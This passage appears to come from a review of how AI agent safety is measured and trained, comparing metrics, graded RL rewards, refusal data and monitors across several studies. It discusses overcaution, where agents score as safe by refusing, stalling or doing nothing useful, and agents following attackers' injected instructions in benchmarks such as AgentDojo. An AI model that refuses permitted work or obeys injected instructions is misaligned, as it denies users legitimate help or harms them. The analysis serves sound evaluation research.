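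Evaluators also have to report the rate of safe success alongside the harm rate. The Dream API, a commercial service for controlling robots, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but succeeded safely in only 28% of them, all on tasks where the right response was to refuse or stop. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it didn't carry out a safe instruction to place a plate.

Some of that credit may be undeserved. When a task is unsafe, the researchers count every harmless run as a safe success, whether the robot refused or did nothing. Such tasks make up 29 of the 92 in the full simulated test, so a robot that never moved would still have a safe success rate of 31.5%.

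### Safe or incapable?

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish caution from incapacity by testing single decisions instead of whole runs. They collected 700 risky moments from real use of more than 130 Chinese phone apps. For each one, an agent received the user's instruction, the recent actions and the current screen, and had to choose the next action.

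For example, a user asks for a song, and the app demands a paid subscription before the download. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe action is to tap the subscription button. An agent might also tap somewhere irrelevant or leave the page. That costs the user nothing, but it doesn't show that the agent recognised the problem. Tang, Zhang and colleagues count this as failing to do anything useful, and they calculate two different rates:

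- harmlessness = 1 − unsafe rate
- conditional safety = safe rate / (safe rate + unsafe rate)

Harmlessness gives an agent credit for useless actions, while conditional safety excludes them. The table shows the results for the 684 cases that could be scored automatically, along with each agent's score on ordinary phone use.

| Agent | Ordinary use | Safe action | Unsafe action | No useful action | Conditional safety |
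|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 59.2% | 14.2% | 26.6% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 15.9% | 34.8% | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |
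| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM was harmless in 90.5% of cases, slightly more often than Gemini, but it took the safe action in only 19.0%. A test that counted only harm would rank it second of the eight agents.

An experiment with five models supports the view that useless actions mostly reflect inability. When Tang, Zhang and colleagues removed the screenshots, the average share of useless actions rose from 35% to 77%, and unsafe actions fell from 13% to 4%. Judged by unsafe actions alone, the models looked about three times safer without the screenshots, even though the share of safe actions also fell, from 52% to 19%.

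Across the eight agents, skill at ordinary phone use correlated strongly with taking either a safe or an unsafe action instead of a useless one (r = 0.91), but only weakly with conditional safety (r = 0.24). With only eight agents, these correlations are rough, but the safety gap between two agents with similar skill was large. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary use, although Claude was allowed a larger error in where it clicked. Claude's conditional safety was 88%, and MobileAgent's was 31%.

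#### The limits of conditional safety

Conditional safety can mislead too, because each agent's rate covers a different set of cases. AutoGLM's rate is higher than Kimi's, but AutoGLM took a relevant action in only 195 cases, compared with 423 for Kimi. AutoGLM did best on screens that called for the user's confirmation, where it never took the unsafe action. When the instruction was harmful, its conditional safety was only 33%, compared with 41% for Kimi. An agent that took one safe action and 683 useless ones would have a conditional safety of 100%. Evaluations should therefore report the rate alongside the share of cases in which the agent took a relevant action.

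Useless actions don't always reflect incapacity either. In 98 of the 2,390 cases in this group, the agent asked the user what to do when the expected safe action was something else, such as closing a window. Counting these requests as safe raises AutoGLM's safe rate from 19.0% to 23.5% and doesn't change the ranking. On a smaller set of cases, Gemini's share of useless actions rose from 30.0% to 46.5% when the prompt required less confirmation from the user.

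A safe next action doesn't guarantee a safe run. An agent may correctly close a fake dialog and leak a password two steps later. Tang, Zhang and colleagues intend their test to complement tests of whole runs.

#### Separating the two in whole runs

An evaluator of whole runs can separate caution from incapacity by recording whether the agent reached the hazard:

trigger rate = share of runs that reach the hazard × share of those runs that trigger it

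Suppose a weak agent reaches the phishing page in 20% of runs and types the password in half of those, so its trigger rate is 10%. A stronger agent reaches the page in 90% of runs and types the password in 15% of those, so its trigger rate is 13.5%. The weak agent has the lower rate only because it reaches the page less often. If it navigated as well as the stronger agent without becoming more careful, its trigger rate would rise to 45%.

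This calculation doesn't work when the hazard is on the screen from the start, because every agent then reaches it. Testing agents on clean versions of the same tasks, without the hazard, can help. If an agent fails both versions, its failure on the hazardous one is weak evidence of caution. *OSGuard* uses only tasks that the tested agent can complete without the hazard. This works well for one agent, but those tasks may be too hard for another. A comparison of several agents should use the same tasks for all of them and report each agent's results on the clean versions.

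### Combining capability and safety in one score

Developers still want a single number for ranking agents. One common choice is the harmonic mean of capability, C, and attack avoidance, V (1 minus the attack success rate):

H = 2·C·V / (C + V)

An agent that refuses everything has a C of 0, so its H is also 0, however safe it is. The harmonic mean also penalises a gap between C and V more than a simple average does. Taking C as the score on ordinary phone use and V as harmlessness, AutoGLM's simple average is 59%, about the same as MobileAgent's, but its harmonic mean is 41%, compared with 58% for MobileAgent.

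However, the harmonic mean can't correct a misleading input, and both agents get credit for useless actions through V. Kimi scores 59% this way, almost the same as MobileAgent, although Kimi took the safe action more than twice as often.

The formula also fixes the relative weight of capability and safety regardless of the harm at stake. A small gain in V raises H by (C/V)² times as much as an equal gain in C. At C = 50% and V = 99%, a percentage point of safety adds only about a quarter as much to H as a percentage point of capability. If the agent then completes 51% of its tasks but lets attacks succeed in 3% of cases instead of 1%, H rises from 66.4% to 66.9%. If each successful attack emptied a bank account, the agent would be worse despite its higher score.

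Other aggregate scores can hide similar tradeoffs. Kang and colleagues report an aggregate score for capability and safety that was highest after a training stage that improved completion but lost some of the earlier safety gain. Such a score is useful for choosing between training runs as long as the separate capability and safety scores are reported with it.

### Repeating each task

Even the four rates don't show whether an agent is reliable on a particular task. Suppose two agents attempt each task five times, and each triggers a risk in 20% of runs. If the first always triggers a risk on the same fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, it will be safe in all five attempts on 80% of tasks. If the second has a 20% chance of triggering a risk on every attempt, whatever the task, it will be safe in all five attempts on only about 33% of tasks (0.8⁵). A developer could block the first agent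 from its dangerous tasks, but the second needs supervision on all of them.

In *BARC-Bench*, Li, Luu and colleagues gave four agents five attempts at each of 110 office tasks. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. The ranking changes if one safe attempt per task is enough.

| Agent | Safe in all five attempts | Safe in some | Safe in none |
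|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26 tasks | 25 tasks | 59 tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 tasks | 47 tasks | 53 tasks |

DeepSeek acted safely in at least one attempt on 57 tasks and Gemini on 51, but a user who delegates the same job every week would be better off with Gemini. These figures overstate the danger in everyday work, because Li, Luu and colleagues kept only tasks on which another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually acted unsafely.

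These figures also count stopping to ask the user as safe, so an agent that answered every request with a question would score 100%. Li, Luu and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure doesn't fully capture usefulness, and they judged completion more coarsely and with less human checking. Also reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes safely in all five attempts would reveal an agent that only asks questions.

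Evaluators also need to repeat runs because serious triggers may be rare. With the safeguards from *LEASH*, four models caused no harm in 13 runs each on a physical robot. If the runs were independent, a model with a true harm rate of 21% would have about a 5% chance of causing no harm in 13 runs. To rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 300 runs without harm.

### A minimum report

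A useful report gives four rates for each type of task, with slightly different categories for clean and misuse tasks.

| Type of task | Rates to report |
|---|---|
| Clean | Completed; refused or stopped; failed in another way; caused unplanned harm |
| Environment-risk, with a safe path | Safe success; unsafe success; safe failure; unsafe failure |
| Environment-risk, without a safe path | The same four, with a deliberate stop as the desired result |
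| Misuse | Refused; did nothing harmful but didn't refuse; attempted the harm and failed; carried out the harm |

For environment-risk tasks, the report should also distinguish safe failures in which the agent deliberately stopped from other safe failures. On misuse tasks, counting refusals separately from harmless inaction avoids crediting a robot with good judgment when it merely failed to act.

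Refusals on clean tasks show how much useful work the agent's caution prevents. A developer should measure them where the agent will work, because behaviour in a simulator may not carry over. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks involving people in the *LEASH* simulation. On the physical robot, neither model managed to move a cleaver around a person's hand or to hand someone a small knife, and in many of these trials the tested models didn't start the required movement. Those tasks carry a risk, but each could be finished safely, and a harm rate alone would make the inaction look like an improvement.

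To show how reliable the agent is, the report should state how many times the agent attempted each task, and on what share of tasks it was safe every time, sometimes and never. It should also state the share of tasks that the agent completed safely every time. The total number of runs should be included because a trigger rate of zero is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs.

At least one test score should use different weights from the training reward. A high average under the training weights shows that the agent learned to earn that reward, but if those weights give too much credit for completing a task unsafely, the test score will too. The developer should base the test weights on a separate estimate of the harm and choose them before seeing the results. Ideally, the test should also use a different detector, in case the agent has learned to exploit the one used in training.

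Given the four rates, readers can compute their own score by multiplying each rate by the value they give that outcome and adding the results. If safe success is worth 1 and stopping 0, the cautious agent from the start of this section scores higher than the reckless one whenever unsafe success is worth less than one third. If any outcome with a leaked password is worth −9, then of the three agents that tied at 0.5, the reckless one scores −9, the cautious one 0.33 and the erratic one −4.

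## Do graded rewards produce agents that are safer and still useful?

The best test would be to train one agent several times on the same tasks, changing only the reward levels, and count the four outcomes each time. *AgentDoG 1.5* trains an agent with graded levels and tests it for both safety and usefulness, but it doesn't make this comparison. Other studies either vary the levels for a different kind of model or train agents without rewarding safety.

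### An agent trained with graded levels

The agent in *AgentDoG 1.5* is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. Its reinforcement learning (RL) stage used 15,222 tasks in simulated environments with 323 tools. On environment-risk tasks, unsafe success earned a reward of 0.5 and safe failure earned 0.25. The agent attempted each task eight times and was trained with GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares attempts at the same task. Both algorithms usually divide by the standard deviation of the rewards across those attempts, so the gaps between reward levels probably varied during training.

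The experiment compares four versions of the model: the original, one trained only by imitating recorded runs (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), one trained only by RL, and one trained by SFT and then RL. The AgentDojo benchmark tests agents on tasks where emails, webpages and documents contain attackers' instructions. AgentDyn uses the same type of attack in longer tasks involving shopping, code repositories and daily errands. All figures are percentages.

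| Test | Original | SFT | RL | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: harm score (lower is better) | 57.5 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 18.0 |
| AgentHarm: harmful requests refused | 28.4 | 75.0 | 59.1 | 77.3 |
| AgentHarm: score on harmless tasks | 83.6 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 84.2 |
| AgentSafetyBench: safe runs | 34.4 | 53.2 | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| AgentSecurityBench: attacks that succeed | 90.4 | 23.8 | 65.0 | 46.8 |
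| AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | 77.2 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 53.0 |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | 71.6 | 35.3 | 69.6 | 48.4 |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 10.5 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | 49.4 | 6.1 | 19.4 | 22.8 |
| AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | 43.6 | 2.5 | 20.6 | 18.6 |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeed | 12.1 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 3.1 |
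| Accuracy of function calls | 76.0 | 81.1 | 67.8 | 81.3 |

RL alone made the agent safer on every safety measure. On AgentDojo, it more than halved the attack success rate with almost no loss of usefulness, and the agent completed slightly more tasks when there was no attack. On other tests, the agent became much less useful. It completed fewer than half as many AgentDyn tasks, its score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell by 19 points, and its function calls became less accurate.

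RL had a different effect on the agent that had already been through SFT. All six measures of usefulness improved, most of them substantially, and the agent handled openly harmful requests slightly better. (The refusal rates are consistent with a test of 176 requests, which would make the improvement four more refusals.) But attacks succeeded more often in all three tests that measure them, and almost twice as often on AgentSecurityBench.

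These results come from the best of the checkpoints saved every 50 training steps. *AgentDoG 1.5* doesn't state which tests were used to choose it. If they were the same tests that produced these results, the results somewhat overstate what RL typically achieves.

### Why did attacks succeed more often after RL?

The reward levels are one possible cause, because an unsafe success scores above average among safe failures but below average among safe successes. After SFT, the agent finished few tasks, so its unsafe successes were probably compared mostly with safe failures. The original model finished far more tasks, so its unsafe successes were more often compared with safe ones. The same reward levels could therefore raise the attack success rate of an agent that finishes few tasks and lower that of a more capable one. In all three attack tests, the rate did rise from the SFT model's low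 starting point and fall from the original model's high one.

Another possibility is that RL simply restored the agent's abilities. An agent that can do more of what the user asks can also do more of what an attacker asks. This effect can be strong. In another *AgentDoG 1.5* experiment, training the model to imitate only ordinary tool use lowered its completion rate under attack on AgentDojo from 71.6% to 31.0%. The attack success rate also fell, from 10.5% to 4.8%, even though the training included no safety examples.

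Dividing the attack success rate by the completion rate under attack helps distinguish between the two explanations. The table gives this ratio as successful attacks per 100 completed user tasks.

| Training | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 28 |
| SFT on ordinary tool use only | 16 | 45 |
| SFT with safety examples | 2 | 39 |
| RL only | 7 | 35 |
| SFT with safety examples, then RL | 6 | 17 |

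On AgentDojo, training the agent to imitate ordinary tool use barely changed the ratio, which is consistent with the agent only becoming less capable. Adding the safety examples cut the ratio to 2, and RL then raised it to 6. If RL had only restored the agent's ability, the ratio would have stayed near 2, so the agent seems to have lost some of its resistance to attacks. RL brought the ratio to about the same value from both starting points, which is consistent with a reward that tolerates some unsafe successes.

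On AgentDyn, by contrast, RL after SFT reduced the ratio from 39 to 17, so the agent gained more in usefulness than it lost in security. The 39 is unreliable because the SFT agent completed only 2.5% of its tasks under attack. Even so, the attack success rate rose less than the completion rate did, and the agent's recovered ability could explain the entire increase in attack success.

The agent may also have forgotten some of what it learned from the safety examples. Those examples contained risks in several places, including tool descriptions, while the RL tasks had attacks only in the user's request or in content such as documents, notes and messages. AgentSecurityBench also tests attacks through the agent's memory and backdoors, which the RL tasks gave it no obvious practice in resisting. That could explain why security declined most on this test.

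Retraining from the SFT model with only the two middle reward values swapped could separate these causes. If the reward levels were responsible, the attack success rate should rise less. *AgentDoG 1.5* does not vary the levels in its main experiments or in the appendix on this training. The test would need nearly 800 attacked runs per agent to distinguish an attack success rate of 3% from one of 1% with reasonable reliability.

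### Which version is most useful?

*AgentDoG 1.5* concludes that SFT followed by RL gives the best combination of safety and usefulness. Whether that is right depends on how harmful a successful attack is. Suppose each completed user task adds 1 point and each successful attack subtracts k points. The table shows which of the four versions would score highest under attack, or whether an agent that did nothing and scored 0 would beat them all.

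| Cost of a successful attack (k) | Best on AgentDojo | Best on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Original model | Original model |
| 2 | RL only | Original model |
| 5 | RL only | SFT, then RL |
| 20 | SFT only | Doing nothing |

On AgentDojo, SFT followed by RL is never the best choice. If one successful attack cancels out fewer than about nine completed tasks, either the original model or the RL-only agent scores higher. If it cancels out more, the SFT-only agent does. On AgentDyn, SFT followed by RL scores highest when a successful attack cancels out between about three and six completed tasks. Every run behind this table contained an attack. Most runs in ordinary use don't, which favours agents that complete more tasks.

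Graded rewards can make an agent safer while keeping it useful, as the RL-only results on AgentDojo show, but the same training made that agent much less useful on AgentDyn. The comparison also can't show whether a conjunctive reward would have done better or worse.

### How much safety came from imitation?

Much of the safety in these experiments came from recorded examples, and filtering those examples made the agent safer. In *AgentDoG 1.5*, a judge model removed about an eighth of the 32,787 safety examples, those in which the agent had not handled the risk properly. Training on the filtered set instead of the unfiltered one lowered the harm score on AgentHarm from 31.9% to 20.3% and the attack success rate on AgentSecurityBench from 34.7% to 23.8%. The agent's function calls also became slightly more accurate.

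SFT also caused most of the loss in usefulness that RL later reversed, though not always by making the model more cautious. On AgentDojo, the completion rate without attacks fell from 77.2% to 36.1% after SFT on ordinary tool-use examples alone, then rose slightly to 42.5% when the researchers added the filtered safety examples. On AgentDyn, the ordinary examples halved the completion rate to 25.0%, and the safety examples cut it further to 6.1%. RL's later gains in usefulness therefore came partly from correcting a poor match between the imitation data and the tests.

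Kang and colleagues examined more closely how different examples affect their screen-operating agent. OSWorld measures how many ordinary desktop tasks the agent completes. OS-BLIND measures how often the agent avoids harm in situations where following harmless-looking instructions could cause it. They trained all the imitation variants for the same number of steps.

| Training | OSWorld: tasks completed | OS-BLIND: harm avoided |
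|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3.5-9B) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and avoided hazards | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and extra refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, avoided hazards and refusals | 49.7% | 66.3% |
| The same, then RL | 54.2% | 64.3% |

Learning to complete tasks hardly improved safety. Qwen3.7-Plus, the much stronger model that supplied the ordinary demonstrations, completed 73.3% of OSWorld tasks but avoided harm in only 5.0% of OS-BLIND tasks.

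Almost all the improvement on OS-BLIND came from 81 refusals, about 3% of the full set of examples. Without them, the agent avoided harm in 13.0% of tasks instead of 66.3%. Kang and colleagues think the base model was already able to refuse. They argue that agents trained to complete tasks never see examples of when to stop, and that a few refusals are enough to teach them this.

The 460 examples of avoided hazards helped the agent complete ordinary tasks. When the researchers replaced them with more refusals, the agent avoided harm about as often, but its completion rate on those tasks was 6.5 percentage points lower.

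OS-BLIND doesn't distinguish an agent that finishes the task safely from one that refuses or gets lost, so the 66.3% could consist largely of runs in which the agent didn't finish the task. The agent didn't refuse everything, since it still completed half of the OSWorld tasks, but the results don't show how often it completed OS-BLIND tasks safely.

#### RL without a reward for safety

Kang and colleagues then used RL to improve task completion. The share of OSWorld tasks completed rose by 4.5 percentage points, and the share of OS-BLIND tasks in which the agent avoided harm fell by 2 points. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 300 tasks, so the decline amounts to about six tasks. The margin of error for a rate near 65% on 300 tasks is about 5 points, so the decline could be due to chance.

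The agent kept its caution in this stage without a reward for safety, but this does not show that such a reward is unnecessary. The training was short, and all 961 tasks were clean, so the agent had nothing to gain from unsafe behaviour. On hazardous tasks, a completion-only reward would have given full marks to unsafe successes and might have weakened the agent's caution much faster.

By contrast, *AgentDoG 1.5* included hazardous tasks in its RL stage and gave unsafe success half the full reward, and attacks succeeded more often afterward. The two experiments differ in their models, tests and length of training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the reward levels. It suggests that adding hazardous tasks to RL can make agents less safe if completing them unsafely earns too much reward.

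### Changing only the reward levels

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) directly compared a binary reward with a graded one in *StepSafe*, but they trained a monitor, not an agent that acts. The monitor reads what an agent has done so far and its proposed next action, then lets the action proceed, asks for clarification or stops the agent.

The researchers used GPT-5.6 Luna to mark three points in each unsafe run: when the risk first becomes visible, when the agent breaks the rules, and the last moment when the harm can be prevented. Their graded reward depends on when the monitor makes its decision.

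| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible risk yet | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, rules not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Action that breaks the rules, harm preventable later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rules broken, harm still preventable later | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The binary reward is 1 if the monitor correctly intervenes or correctly lets the agent continue, and 0 otherwise. It doesn't distinguish between asking and stopping. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each reward, using the same algorithm and no prior imitation stage.

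| Result | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs stopped at some point | 62.9% | 71.7% |
| Unsafe runs first stopped exactly where the rules are broken | 26.5% | 30.7% |
| Unsafe runs with no intervention in time | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Safe runs left alone | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Youden's index | 41.0 | 41.2 |

With the graded reward, the monitor stopped more unsafe runs outright, as intended. But it was hardly better at telling safe runs from unsafe ones, as measured by Youden's index (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate). This makes sense because the boundary between continuing and intervening is the same in both rewards, and the extra levels mainly affect whether the monitor asks or stops.

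When Gu and colleagues trained their full method with three random seeds, Youden's index had a standard deviation of 0.8. If the simpler versions vary as much, the 0.2-point difference here could easily be due to chance. The difference of almost 9 points in how many unsafe runs the monitor stopped is much harder to attribute to chance.

#### The effect of a single level

In another experiment, Gu and colleagues raised the full method's reward for correctly letting an agent continue from 1 to 1.25, keeping the data and training budget fixed. The monitor then left 84.3% of safe runs alone, up from 80.0%, but failed to intervene in time in 32.4% of unsafe runs, up from 27.6%.

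This is good evidence that the size of a reward gap can matter, at least for a monitor. For decisions made before any risk is visible, the gap between the rewards for right and wrong decisions grew only from 2 to 2.25. This change could affect training because Gu and colleagues compare each decision with others made at the same point in the same run, without dividing by the standard deviation. Valid decisions at this stage earn only two different rewards, so the division in standard GRPO would have cancelled the change completely.

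Youden's index fell from 53.0 to 48.3, which means that the share of unsafe runs the monitor flagged at any point fell by 9 points, from 73.0% to 64.0%, while the gain on safe runs was only 4.3 points. The loss in timely intervention was smaller, but that measure leaves out one of the five tests. Designers can't tell the size of the trade-off from the size of a reward adjustment, so they have to measure the result.

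#### From monitors to agents

Training a monitor is easier than training an agent, partly because the monitor learns from recorded runs, where letting an action proceed never changes what happens next. Each step is also labeled with the correct answer, whereas an agent has to find a safe path by trying actions and may never find one. Graded levels could help or hurt that search, and the monitor experiment can't show which.

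Imitation also helped the monitor. Imitation alone raised Youden's index from 28.5 to 46.2, while RL alone, with the graded reward, raised it to 41.2. Imitation followed by RL raised it to 51.9.

An agent carrying out a task can face the same choice between continuing, asking and stopping. Kang and colleagues describe *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* as training agents in sandboxed tool environments to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. If the results for monitors carry over, the reward levels for asking and stopping would clearly affect which of the two such an agent prefers, but would have less effect on whether it recognises the danger.

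### Credit for a useful refusal

Another worry is that rewarding safe failure makes a model too cautious. OpenAI's experiment with chatbots gives some evidence about this. Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's. One learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it. The other learned safe completion, with the reward that multiplies helpfulness by safety and gives credit for useful refusals. Both had the same architecture and amount of safety training.

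Human reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour. Three to five people judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety policy.

| Human judgment | Refusal training | Safe-completion training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% |

Safe-completion training also produced a third fewer answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. When reviewers weighed safety and helpfulness together, they preferred the safe-completion model's answers much more often.

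In an automated evaluation of about 9,000 real requests, safety improved on ambiguous requests, which could have either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones, except for a small decline on malicious requests about illicit activity. Helpfulness improved most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4.

That gain partly reflects the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, while an answer with safety information or suitable alternatives can score 2 or 3, and the new reward trained the model to give such answers. The human results are more convincing because the reviewers used their own judgment. In the automated evaluation of 620 requests related to biological risks, both models scored about the same on safety, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher on helpfulness.

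The model's remaining unsafe answers also became less harmful, as one would expect from a reward that takes severity into account. The difference between GPT-5 and the older o3 is more striking, though the two models differ in many other ways. Graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe biology answers and 42.7% of o3's.

The controlled experiment changed the imitation stage as well as the reward. The earlier examples either complied or refused, while the new ones answered fully, answered within limits, or declined and offered alternatives. Some or all of the improvement could come from those examples. Still, the training method that made the model more helpful included a reward for good refusals, so rewarding them doesn't necessarily make a model too cautious.

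Agents may benefit less from graded rewards than chatbots do. A chatbot can explain the general principle behind a dangerous procedure and leave out the details, but an agent often can't stop halfway through making a payment or deleting a file. Graded rewards would work better for requests that are only partly harmful, because an agent could do the harmless part and explain why it left out the rest.

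### Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

An agent that behaves safely on its training tasks may not do so on others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that poor training methods are only part of the reason, because safe behaviour is also harder to generalise than ordinary competence.

The argument is that a small change in the task can greatly change which action is safe, so an agent that extrapolates from familiar tasks is likely to get it wrong. Suppose an agent has learned to create a customer record and must now edit one. The clicks are similar, but editing might require the customer's consent even though creating doesn't.

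Slutzky and colleagues make this precise for simple control systems, in which the best action is a fixed matrix multiplied by the system's current state. They treat the best controller as a function of the task and measure its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A higher constant generally makes a function harder to learn from examples. Under certain conditions, they prove that

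L(safe) ≥ c × L(unsafe)

L(safe) is the constant for controllers that must withstand the worst possible disturbances, and L(unsafe) is the constant for controllers that ignore them. The factor c depends on the system and can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be less than 1, in which case the result doesn't guarantee that safety is harder. In the simulated systems, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher with the safety requirement.

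They then tested the idea on a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, which learned to handle customer records in a simulated browser by imitating GPT-5.2. In one version, GPT-5.2 followed safety rules, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning them about invalid email addresses. In the other, it had no safety rules. The table shows how much Llama's behaviour differed from GPT-5.2's, along with results for a simulated drone.

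| Agent and teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, unsafe teacher | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Drone, teacher avoids dangerous areas | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Drone, teacher withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Drone, unsafe teacher | 0.3 | 24.8 |

The language model, Llama-3.2-1B, imitated both teachers about equally well on the training tasks. On new tasks, its error rose 57% with the safe teacher and only 7% with the unsafe one. The model is very small by current standards, and a larger one might generalise better. The error also measures distance from the teacher, not harm. A model could differ from its teacher in a harmless way, or differ only slightly and still leak a password.

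Slutzky and colleagues studied only imitation, so they didn't test whether rewards have the same problem. There is no obvious reason reward levels would solve it. A level of −9 for leaking a password gives the training algorithm a measure of how bad the leak was in a training run, but it doesn't show the agent what a leak would look like in an unfamiliar program.

The other experiments only partially support this pattern. *AgentDoG 1.5* tested its agents on benchmarks separate from its simulated training tasks, so its results already reflect some generalisation. After RL alone, both resistance to attacks and the ability to complete tasks carried over to AgentDojo. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded less often than before, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks.

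The results of Kang and colleagues fit the argument better. The examples of avoided hazards helped their agent only a little on OS-BLIND, while the refusals transferred far more successfully. This may be because stopping is nearly the same action in every program, whereas finishing safely depends on the details of the task. If so, an agent could learn to stop in unfamiliar situations well before it learns to finish safely in them, and a falling trigger rate on new tasks could come mostly from safe failures.
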